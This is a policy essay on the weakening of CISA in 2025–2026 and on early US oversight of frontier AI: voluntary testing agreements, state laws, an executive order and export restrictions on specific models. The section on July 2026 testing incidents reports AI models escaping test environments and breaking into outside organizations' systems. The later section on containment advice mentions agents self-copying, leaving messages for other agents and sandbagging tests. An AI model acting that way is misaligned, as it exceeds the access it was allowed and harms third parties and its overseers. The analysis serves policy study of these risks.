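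This idea is attractive because it would give regulators evidence of performance, which neither the NIST framework nor most sector rules provide. But while a film that stops playing does little harm, a power company can't switch off substations at random. It could test backup systems or a copy of its network, but that would give the regulator less evidence. Random failures are also easier to survive than an attacker who deliberately disables a system and its backup together. Continuous attack testing addresses that problem better. Healey sits on the advisory board of Praetorian, which sells such testing.

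Healey accepts that few regulated firms could do all this today. He suggests starting with cloud providers, which could then offer the tools to their customers, and excusing capable firms from some checklist requirements. His model is Basel II, an international banking agreement that let sophisticated banks use their own methods to measure operational risk. But regulators later abandoned that approach, partly because results from different banks' models were hard to compare. A cyber regulator would need to specify the tests closely enough to make firms' results comparable.

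### The suppliers that sector rules miss

A power company, a hospital and a bank may run the same software but have three different regulators. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day. That was an accident, but the Russian spies who broke into SolarWinds had already used a software update to reach many organizations at once. A sector regulator can tell its own firms to prepare for such a failure, but it usually can't tell the supplier to test its updates more carefully.

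The grid standards show the limits of regulating suppliers through their customers. Since 2020, power companies have had to plan for risks from their suppliers, for example by asking suppliers to tell them about security incidents. But FERC has no authority over the suppliers, and a small power company is unlikely to get a large software maker to change its contract. The approach is also wasteful. If 1,000 companies each spent $20,000 investigating the same supplier, they would spend $20 million to learn much the same thing.

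The federal government has more bargaining power because it buys so much software. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* (Starks, 2026) describes coming rules that would make contractors follow NIST security standards and report breaches within 72 hours. These rules protect sensitive government information that contractors hold, so they don't directly make contractors' products safer for other customers. Daniel expects that everyone would benefit if the government also demanded software with fewer flaws, because developers wouldn't use a separate process for other customers. That is plausible for the code itself, but suppliers can still charge extra for security features, as Microsoft did for the activity logs that let the State Department discover the 2023 breach. Purchasing rules also don't affect a company that makes pump controllers and never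 sells to the government.

CIRCIA would cover some of these suppliers, including makers of important software and industrial control equipment, but would only require them to report their own incidents. Daniel would also require software makers to write safer code and ship their products with secure settings on by default. The argument for secure defaults comes from pensions, where fewer than 5% of employees leave a plan that enrolls them automatically, while only about half join one they have to sign up for. A rule requiring secure defaults would be fairly simple to write and check, but it would have to apply to suppliers in every sector, and no existing regulator has that authority.

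## 2025–2026: How CISA lost staff, advisers and legal footing

When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, CISA's work with private companies still depended mostly on free advice and personal contacts. Over the next two years, the agency lost about a third of its staff and many of its channels to industry, and Congress twice let the 2015 information-sharing law lapse. CISA's legal powers hardly changed, so its decline is useful evidence about which parts of an overseer a hostile or distracted government can easily remove.

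### How many people and how much money

CISA has lost roughly a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*. At a hearing in November 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin put the loss at 1,000 people, Gooding (2026) reports in *Trump's pick for internet security chief questioned over "cyber 9/11" fears*.

Karpf wrote in April 2026 that CISA had lost a much higher share, about two-thirds of its operational workforce, and was working at 38% of capacity. But Karpf counts only about 1,000 departures and lists a government shutdown among the causes. DHS funding had lapsed that February, so the higher figure probably includes people sent home temporarily, and a third is the better estimate of the lasting loss.

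The budget figures are confusing too. For fiscal year 2026, the White House asked Congress to cut CISA's budget by about $495 million. Lawmakers in both parties favored a cut of $134 million, according to MeriTalk. McKay (2026) reports in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* that the final cut was around $300 million.

One budget document for 2027 put the proposed cut to CISA at $707 million, and another implied $361 million. CyberScoop suggests the documents used different starting points because Congress had not yet passed DHS's 2026 budget. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* compares the request with 2025 funding and finds a cut of $386 million, or 13.4%. Slotkin said at the hearing that the administration had cut $385 million, which appears to be this proposed cut rather than money CISA had already lost. Congress has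 not agreed to the cut, and the government is running on temporary funding until December 11.

Some of the losses fell on organizations with few alternatives. In late August 2026 CISA stopped offering infrastructure owners six kinds of free security assessment, calling them redundant. James Lewis, a researcher who helped shape earlier cyber policy, told McKay about local water utilities with around 12 employees, one of whom handles security in his spare time. The 2027 request would also pay for about 240 fewer penetration tests, a cut of about 60%, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In these tests, CISA's staff try to break into an organization's systems to find weaknesses it can fix. The request would remove 71 field advisers but add 50 junior coordinators to work with the states.

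CISA is hiring again. *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) reports that about 400 candidates were going through hiring or security clearance in November, and that the agency planned to hire at least 600 more. Together, they would roughly replace the people who left. But Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told McKay that the hiring was "not durable" while the White House was asking for deeper cuts. New staff would also need time to rebuild relationships. An industry source told Axios that companies no longer knew whom at CISA to share threat intelligence with. Two ISACs made a similar complaint about turnover at DHS in 2005.

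### Almost two years without a confirmed director

CISA has not had a Senate-confirmed director since January 2025. Trump's first nominee, Sean Plankey, waited months for a vote because of "holds", which let a single senator delay a nomination. Karpf lists four holds. Ron Wyden wanted DHS to release a report on telecommunications security, Rick Scott objected to a Coast Guard shipbuilding contract, and Ted Budd and Thom Tillis wanted hurricane relief. Wyden's complaint plainly concerned cybersecurity policy, although Karpf says none of the four did.

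Plankey withdrew in 2026. In November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, chief information security officer at the data analytics company Palantir. At his hearing on November 19, LoSapio promised to analyze the gaps the cuts had left but would not say that CISA needed more money (Matishak, 2026, *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*). He also denied that there had been an attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. Wyden, a Democrat, and Tillis, a Republican, then planned holds on him too (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*). Democrats will take control of the Senate in January, so LoSapio has little time to be confirmed.

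The White House's cyber office also lost its leader in November, when Sean Cairncross left as national cyber director. Jay Clayton, who is director of national intelligence and runs the White House's AI task force, is filling in. The office is established in law, but it has shrunk during Trump's second term.

### The review board and the confidential councils

On the new administration's first day, DHS dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, saying it wanted to stop the misuse of resources. One of the committees was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was investigating how Salt Typhoon had broken into American telecommunications companies. The board never finished that review. President Biden had created it by executive order, so the new administration could dismiss its members without Congress's permission.

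Two months later DHS ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, a legal framework that had let companies meet officials in confidence since 2006. Federal law normally requires groups that advise the government to announce their meetings, admit the public and make their records available, but the Homeland Security Act lets the secretary exempt a group, and the council was exempt. Several power companies could therefore meet together with CISA and the Department of Energy to discuss a shared weakness without revealing it to attackers. After March 2025 companies could still call CISA individually, and the 2015 law still protected technical data about threats, but their lawyers had reason to worry about group discussions that went beyond such data.

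Cybersecurity Dive reports that the 2027 budget request treats the advisory councils as closed. According to AFCEA, an association for defense and technology professionals, the request includes no money for managing them. It would also close the division that handles CISA's relations with outside groups, keeping only one of its teams and moving that team elsewhere.

### The lapses of the 2015 information-sharing law

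Congress gave the 2015 law a ten-year life. It has since renewed the law for only a few months at a time.

| Period | Status of the law |
|---|---|
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed |
| November 12, 2025 to January 30, 2026 | In force under a temporary extension |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed |
| February 3 to September 30, 2026 | In force under a second extension |
| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | In force under a third extension |

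According to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, the February extension applied retroactively to the original expiry date. This helped companies that had shared information during the gaps, but they couldn't have known it would happen when deciding whether to share.

Both parties, the administration and the main business groups support a long renewal of the information-sharing law, but Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has stalled it. Paul wants the law to ban government pressure on social media companies, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). His complaint is mainly about what CISA and the FBI did, and the committee's senior Democrat has accused him of confusing the agency with the law. The House version of the annual defense bill would extend the law for ten years but the Senate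 version would not, according to Starks's *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026).

The harm done by the lapses is hard to measure. CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026) quotes a congressional staffer who predicted that expiry would reduce the flow of threat information by 80 to 90%. Michael Daniel, who co-wrote that article and now runs an alliance of companies that share such information, told Roll Call in October that he hadn't seen "too much change", though the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organizations from joining in. These views are compatible, because the law was in force for all but about seven weeks of the preceding year.

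The six-week lapse in 2025 was a poor test of the staffer's prediction because it coincided with a government shutdown. Any fall in sharing could have happened because officials were absent, not because lawyers were cautious. If the law expires again, companies will lose its legal protections, but CISA's automated sharing system might survive because DHS started building it under older powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026).

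### The administration's reasons

The administration mainly accuses CISA of straying from its job. In its 2027 budget, it said the agency had been "more focused on censorship than on protecting the nation's critical systems". The censorship charge refers to CISA's work on false claims about elections, which included contacts with social media companies. Trump also has a personal dispute with CISA's first director, Chris Krebs. He fired Krebs in 2020 for vouching for the security of the election Trump had lost, and in April 2025 he signed a memorandum that portrayed Krebs as a security threat.

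Karpf, a critic of the cuts, says CISA's election and misinformation work and its rapid growth in staff gave legitimate grounds for reform. Starks reports that the Biden administration denied the work had restricted free speech and said it had already ended. The cuts went far beyond those programs. The 2027 budget request would eliminate 867 positions, and by then the election security program had only 14. The center that analyzes risks to infrastructure would lose most of its budget, though Karpf says it had nothing to do with elections or misinformation.

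The administration also says that some of CISA's work duplicates what others do. The budget request says the changes will use "state and local capabilities" without making CISA less effective. That may be true in states with strong cyber teams, but Lewis's small water utilities suggest that it isn't true everywhere. LoSapio made a more general argument at his hearing: "I don't necessarily believe more money means more security." This is a reasonable point, because CISA never had good evidence that most of its programs worked, but that lack of evidence is also a reason to measure the programs before cutting them.

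The White House's promise to cut regulation is a weak reason for shrinking CISA, which regulates very little. The budget request would cut 223 positions from the chemical plant program, but Congress had already let that program's authority lapse. Most of CISA's other services are an alternative to regulation, so one might expect an administration that dislikes compliance rules to want more of these services.

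Nobody has shown that the cuts made American infrastructure less secure. Daniel says that CISA now issues fewer alerts, but the number of alerts measures the agency's activity rather than the security of infrastructure. A series of failures at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and large banks alarmed senators in November 2026, but officials said the failures were not a coordinated attack.

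### A minor part in the government's AI work

In 2026 the administration had to respond to Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at exploiting software flaws. Other agencies got early access to the model before CISA did, though CISA seemed an obvious agency to help infrastructure owners prepare. CISA also had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025. One source described CISA as "at the table, not in the game". Another told Axios that Nick Andersen, the acting director, joined early White House calls about the model but had little influence.

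DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that CISA got full access to the Mythos Preview model in June, but the White House had not clearly told it how to use the model. A draft of the AI order that Trump signed that month would have put the Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse for software flaws and made CISA one of three bodies helping it. Warning about such flaws had been one of CISA's central jobs.

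In October Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure owners. CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the announcement, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). A month later, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) found that the agency was still missing from public discussion of the task force. CISA's staff may be helping in private, but experts told Geller that the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure owners without the agency.

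On November 12 the task force discussed how to encourage those owners to describe attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). The 2015 law already gave them some of that protection but was due to expire a month later. The council framework had addressed a similar fear until DHS ended the framework.

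### What lasted, by legal basis

| Legal basis | What depended on it | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law with no expiry date | CISA's existence, orders to federal agencies, subpoena power | Still in force |
| Law with an expiry date | Protection for sharing information; chemical plant rules | The first lapsed twice and runs to December 11; the second lapsed in 2023 |
| Yearly funding | Staff, free assessments, field advisers | About a third of staff left; CISA ended six types of assessment |
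| Executive order | Cyber Safety Review Board | DHS dismissed the members in January 2025 |
| Decision by the DHS secretary | Confidential advisory councils | DHS ended the framework in March 2025 |
| Custom | CISA's part in White House policy; companies' regular contacts | Much weaker |

Permanent law held up best, but it preserved CISA's powers better than its ability to use them. CISA could still issue a directive on software flaws in June 2026. But its subpoena power is useful only if analysts have found the exposed equipment and someone has time to call the owner. Members of CISA's advisory committee also lost their seats in January 2025, even though Congress had created the committee by law.

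In January 2026, Congress tried to protect CISA's staffing by telling the agency to keep "sufficient" employees. The instruction was in a statement accompanying a funding bill, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain ‘sufficient’ staffing levels* (2026). Such statements don't have the force of law, though agencies usually take them seriously. A minimum staffing level written into law would have been harder to ignore, although Congress would still have had to fund it every year.

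Congress has more reason to update a law that expires than a permanent one. Daniel wants a medium-length extension of the 2015 law so that Congress has time to update it for AI. But the expiry date also let one committee chairman block a law that most of his colleagues seem to want. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring regular reviews while keeping the law in force until it votes to change it.

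A program's legal basis doesn't fully explain whether it survived. CISA's catalog of exploited flaws began under a directive that the agency could have withdrawn, yet it survived, probably because federal agencies use it and few politicians object to it. The programs that did worst often had powerful opponents or few defenders. One agency's experience under one president can't show how much each factor mattered.

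Karpf wants to protect CISA from future presidents with a new presidential directive and a source of money that a budget proposal can't eliminate. Karpf prefers a directive because Congress would probably spoil a simple law. But the next president could revoke the directive, and only Congress can provide secure funding. Independent funding would also make it harder for Congress to restrain an agency that really had exceeded its mandate.

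## 2023–2026: Frontier AI oversight begins with voluntary agreements

Federal oversight of frontier AI began with a call for private companies to cooperate, much as cyber policy had in 1998. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023), the companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders test their systems before release, and to share information with each other and with governments. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

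The White House gave nobody the job of checking whether the companies kept their commitments. The sector plans of the 2000s had a similar weakness, since DHS often failed to follow up on them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the companies on what they had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. A company that tested its models carefully but said little about it would score badly, so the scores measure openness better than safety. The study also found that the commitments often did not make clear what a company had to do to meet them.

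In October 2023 President Biden went further than President Clinton had by signing Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense, so even this first requirement relied on a power Congress had created for another purpose. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that his administration called the testing requirement overly burdensome.

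### What CAISI can see

The technical work continued under the Trump administration. The Biden administration had set up an AI Safety Institute inside NIST, and in August 2024 the institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and renegotiated the agreements to reflect its own priorities, MeriTalk reports. In May 2026 CAISI also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

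These agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* adds that developers may supply versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. This is valuable because a model that refuses to help with an attack may still be capable of helping. A tester who sees only refusals learns how well the safeguards work, but not what a thief could do with a stolen copy. CISA's powers give it no comparable access to commercial software before release.

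But no law requires a developer to sign an agreement or act on what CAISI finds. Meta still hadn't joined the program in late June 2026, when the White House was publicly urging it to do so, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026). Officials have also described the agreements as covering the models themselves, rather than how safely a company runs its own tests.

CAISI is also small. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the agency's 2026 funding at about $15 million, roughly 0.5% of what CISA received in 2025. The British government's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

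CAISI's standing within the government was weak too. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety reports on their newest models listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have passed on its findings privately, in which case the public cannot judge them.

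### State laws

Some states wrote the binding rules that the federal government would not. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares California's SB 53, signed in September 2025; New York's RAISE Act, signed that December; and Illinois's SB 315, approved by mid-2026. All three require large developers to assess the dangers of their models, take measures to reduce those dangers, and publish a document explaining how they do this. Developers may redact sensitive parts of the document.

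The laws differ most on outside evaluation. Illinois requires developers to get an independent evaluation. California and New York considered this requirement but dropped it, and developers there only have to say whether they used an outside evaluator. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California's deadline depends on how serious the incident is.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, and the later state bills left that requirement out. CSIS observes that the strictest bills failed, while bills close to what companies already did became law. In 2012, the sponsors of the Senate cybersecurity bill likewise gave up mandatory standards to win votes. The AI laws let each developer write much of its own safety plan, as the NIST Cybersecurity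 Framework lets firms set their own targets. But developers must publish the plan, and California can fine a large developer that breaks it.

States moved first on data breaches as well, starting with California in 2002. Researchers could measure the effect of those laws by comparing states, but the same comparison is unlikely to work for frontier AI, because California's law covers nearly all of the handful of frontier developers at once. State AI laws also may not last long enough to study, since a presidential order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge them in court.

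### Mythos and Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected organizations, so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. Mozilla reported that its Firefox team used Mythos to fix more security bugs that month than in the previous 15 months combined (Bailey, 2026, *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn’t Ready*). No law required Anthropic to limit the release, which makes it the best example so far of a developer voluntarily protecting people other than its customers.

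The government was poorly placed to judge the model. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company refused to let it use Anthropic's models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Bailey thinks this label partly explains why officials were caught off guard.

The White House then changed its mind several times. In May, the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that new models might have to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. The chief of staff backed away from the idea that evening. Trump later pulled an order on AI security hours before he was due to sign it. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) cites reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, had persuaded Trump that the order could slow American companies down. According to The Washington Times (2026), the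 withdrawn version would have invited developers to give the government 90 days of early access, and the version Trump signed on June 2 cut this to 30.

The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out a process that works roughly like this:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
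2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

Only the first step can happen without the developer's consent. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or approval before release. Clinton's 1998 directive allowed for regulation if the market failed badly, but this order names no condition that would make its process mandatory. Its definition of a covered frontier model is also narrow, and would exclude a model that was excellent at designing dangerous biological viruses but mediocre at hacking.

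The order directed CISA to help develop the test and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* notes that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, was only to be consulted. OpenAI and others in the industry wanted a civilian agency, rather than the NSA, to do the testing.

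The White House said on August 3 that the voluntary framework was final (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*), but it had not published the framework by September 10 (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). There are good reasons to keep the hacking tests secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them. It is harder to see why the rules for taking part should also be secret.

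### How the government held back two models

The order's promise not to require licenses did not bind the rest of the government for long.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department bars foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 without a license; Anthropic turns both off for everyone |
| June 26 | Commerce lets some trusted partners use Mythos 5; OpenAI limits its new GPT-5.6 models to customers the government has approved |
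| June 30 | Commerce lifts the restrictions on Anthropic |
| July 9 | OpenAI's date for the general release of GPT-5.6 |

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it suspended access for everyone.

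The government apparently believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it saw showed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The company had an interest in saying so, and outsiders could not check either side's account because the government published neither the letter nor its evidence.

Commerce acted under export control law. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department fairly often sends private letters telling, for example, a chip company that it needs a license to supply a particular customer in China, but this letter applied to every foreigner in the world. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it was the first time Commerce had treated an AI model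 itself as controlled technology. The letter also treated using the model over the internet as an export, although the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. A bill before Congress would have given Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

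The restrictions ended after 18 days. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, and that Commerce could bring the restrictions back if the company broke its commitments. Commerce obtained this reporting duty in 18 days, while CISA has been working on the CIRCIA rule for more than four years. But Commerce's version covers only one company, and outsiders had no chance to comment on it.

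Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 but did not order it to. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI sent officials the names of potential customers and received feedback. CAISI then did more testing, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company had a "green light" for a wide release. A White House official objected to that phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted."

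That was probably legally correct. But OpenAI had just watched Commerce force a competitor's two best models off the market, so it had good reason to treat the request as more than a request. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that officials were building "a backdoor licensing regime". This description seems fair, since the process had no published criteria and no appeal. The order's disclaimer gave developers little protection because it applied only to the order's section on frontier models and did not limit Commerce's export powers.

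The EPA and the FCC had also stretched old laws to cover cybersecurity, and both efforts failed within a year. Commerce's letter arguably stretched the law further, but it took effect the same evening, before any court could consider it.

### The testing incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computers during tests of the models' hacking skills. *AI Governance Is Repeating Cybersecurity's Mistakes* (Ivezic, 2026) describes both cases. OpenAI was running its test without an outside evaluator when the models escaped the test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic was working with an outside lab, Irregular. A misunderstanding between the two left test environments connected to the internet, and three models gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems.

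Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed it. Anthropic found the incidents only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to check its own records. It had identified the activity by July 24, notified the affected organizations by July 27 and told the public on July 30.

So detection took about three months and disclosure took six days. A 72-hour reporting deadline that started on July 24 would have ended on July 27, three days before the public announcement. That would have been a small improvement, and it would not have made detection faster. The state laws also may not have covered these break-ins, because they define catastrophic risk by thresholds such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and nobody has reported harm on that scale.

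The case partly supports voluntary disclosure. One company's report led another to discover its own problem, which is what the founders of the ISACs had hoped for. But by late August, Meta and the British AI Security Institute had also announced serious failures to contain AI agents, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Its US policy director, Mackenzie Arnold, argued that voluntary reports had proved insufficient and called for mandatory reporting and the power to investigate serious incidents.

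When Hugging Face's security team asked commercial AI models to analyze the attack, the models refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team switched to a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines, and analyzed about 17,600 of the attacker's actions in hours instead of days. OpenAI and Anthropic both have programs that give vetted defenders fuller access, but each company decides whom to admit. A regulator that judged safeguards only by how much they refused would overlook how refusals can hinder defenders.

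### The case for voluntary standards

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue that the most promising realistic way to govern AI is through private standards, by which they mean voluntary specifications that companies, academics and civil society groups draw up together in an open process. They concede that an ideal regulator would do better, but they think standards should be compared with regulation as it works in practice, because no real institution can be democratic, expert, fast and cheap to enforce all at once. Standards bodies draw on the people who build the technology and can revise a document faster than a legislature can amend a law. Competing standards can also run side by side until it becomes clear which works best, and a good one can spread across borders.

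The events of June 2026 make this case look stronger. If a published standard had specified how well a model's safeguards must resist attempts to get around them, Anthropic would have known what it had to achieve, and Commerce would have had to explain why Fable 5 fell short. But this mainly supports having clear public criteria, which a regulator could also write, and doesn't show that following them should be optional.

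Past standards are less encouraging than they look. Companies have a selfish reason to follow the standard for USB plugs, since a plug that ignores it won't fit anything, but a developer that skips a test for dangerous capabilities has a model that works just as well and reaches customers sooner. Mueller and Yoo include cybersecurity among the fields that standards have come to govern, but the NIST framework is weak evidence for their case. Encryption is a better example, but experts could agree on how to measure it, and few tests of AI safety are close to that yet. Standards can also be slow to write, as NIST found with its early software standards.

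Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that standards are not binding and that large companies may capture the process, but they think careful design and government support can limit both problems. The power grid's security standards suggest that this support might have to include penalties. Those standards still draw on industry expertise, but they are no longer voluntary, because regulators can fine companies that ignore them.

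### Whether AI is repeating cybersecurity's mistakes

Ivezic, a consultant who used to run corporate security teams, thinks AI oversight is roughly where cybersecurity was in 2001. In both cases, the company that made the product also judged whether it was safe and decided what to tell the public. Cybersecurity gradually developed outside testing, rules for disclosing flaws, and breach notification laws. Ivezic says these measures never made systems secure, but the vendor's opinion was no longer the only one that counted. He thinks AI should now have an official body to inspect and discipline evaluators, legal deadlines for reporting incidents, and continuous monitoring of risky tests.

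Much of this is persuasive, especially on monitoring, which might have caught Anthropic's incidents in April. The emphasis on independent evaluators fits the July evidence less well. Ivezic worries that an evaluator the developer chooses and pays will come to serve the developer's interests. But Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about an internet connection, which served neither of them. The British institute, a government body that no developer pays, also had a containment failure. Independence should make an evaluator's conclusions more believable, but it won't make the test environment safer.

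Cybersecurity's solutions were also weaker than the comparison implies. Ivezic admits that companies suffered major breaches after passing their payment card security assessments, and that the body overseeing the assessors has no legal authority. Breach notification laws reduced identity theft only slightly.

AI oversight has also moved faster in some ways. The first state law on frontier models came a little over two years after the first voluntary commitments, while Congress passed a general law on reporting cyber incidents almost 24 years after Clinton's directive. Federal staff now test some models before the public can use them.

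AI oversight most resembles cybersecurity governance in how the government separates expertise from power. CISA knew a good deal about attacks on water systems but could not order a utility to fix anything. CAISI has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, and it seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before Commerce forced the model offline. Transformer reports that those tests had little influence on the decision, which depended more on rival advisers and business leaders who had influence with the president.

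## Which features of CISA would carry over to frontier AI

CISA's tools range from free advice, which companies may ignore, to orders that federal agencies must obey. Whether a tool would work for frontier AI depends partly on why it worked in cybersecurity. Advice is the easiest to judge, because CISA already gives it to AI developers.

### Advice on containing AI agents

In October 2026, CISA, the NSA and CAISI (by then named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Models from several companies had escaped their test environments that summer. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls the practices the government's most detailed advice on securing such environments.

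Much of the advice is ordinary computer security. Developers should give an agent only the access its task needs, block every internet address that isn't on an approved list, and build a way to shut the agent down quickly. They should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the setup, and look for places where an agent could copy itself or leave messages for another agent. Blocking unapproved addresses might well have prevented Anthropic's break-ins.

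NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) also defines a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. Unlike a computer system targeted in a cyber incident, the AI system is the source of a control incident. The harm need not involve hacking. For example, an agent might move money without permission. The agencies don't count actions as uninstructed if an outsider tricked the agent into them with hidden instructions.

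This definition is adequate for advice but too loose for a rule enforced with fines. Suppose testers tell a model to break into an invented company, and a wrong setting directs it to a real one. The model has gone beyond the intended test, but it has also roughly followed its instructions.

The NSA (2026) says the agencies "strongly encourage" organizations to adopt the practices, but the agencies can't make developers adopt them and can't check whether they have. Some of the advice also conflicts with how companies work. According to Johnson, the agencies warn against relying only on AI systems to restrain other AI systems. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Congress that frontier developers do almost exactly that because their tests produce so much data. A developer that followed the advice would probably have to hire more people or run fewer tests,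 mostly to protect people outside the company.

CISA also advises organizations that use AI or have to defend against it. In May 2026, CISA and agencies from five countries, including the NSA, published guidance on adopting AI agents carefully (CISA, 2026). In December, it issued advice on how to more quickly contain intrusions by AI agents (Eddy, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, 2026). CISA's experience is probably more useful for this advisory work, because it has worked with infrastructure owners for years.

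### Free testing

CISA's free tests suit organizations with little expertise, such as a water utility with one part-time security person. But CNAS (2025) observed that a handful of companies hold most of the technical expertise in advanced AI and that the government is trying to catch up. Government testing is still useful to the public because the testers don't work for the AI developer and can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers.

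Developers already let in some outside testers, such as METR and Redwood Research. But the companies control the scope, terms and timing of that work, as Johnson notes in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (2026). CAISI's testing agreements are also voluntary, so it has only limited protection against companies controlling its tests in the same way.

CISA can detect an exposed pump controller over the internet without the owner's help, but no outsider can test an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation. A legal right to test models before release would solve this, though CAISI would also need more staff and money. Johnson's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026) reports that Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration in October to mandate safety standards and independent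 testing.

Free testing for the users of AI would be closer to what CISA does now. A hospital that lets an AI agent schedule operations may be no better at testing the agent than at testing its own network. Haiman Wong and Tiffany Saade want CISA and other agencies to develop public tools for testing agents, according to R Street Institute's *R Street highlights potential CISA role in managing 'agentic' AI deployment risks*, which summarizes their 2025 paper. But CISA would be adding this service while cutting its existing free assessments.

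### A catalog of known dangers

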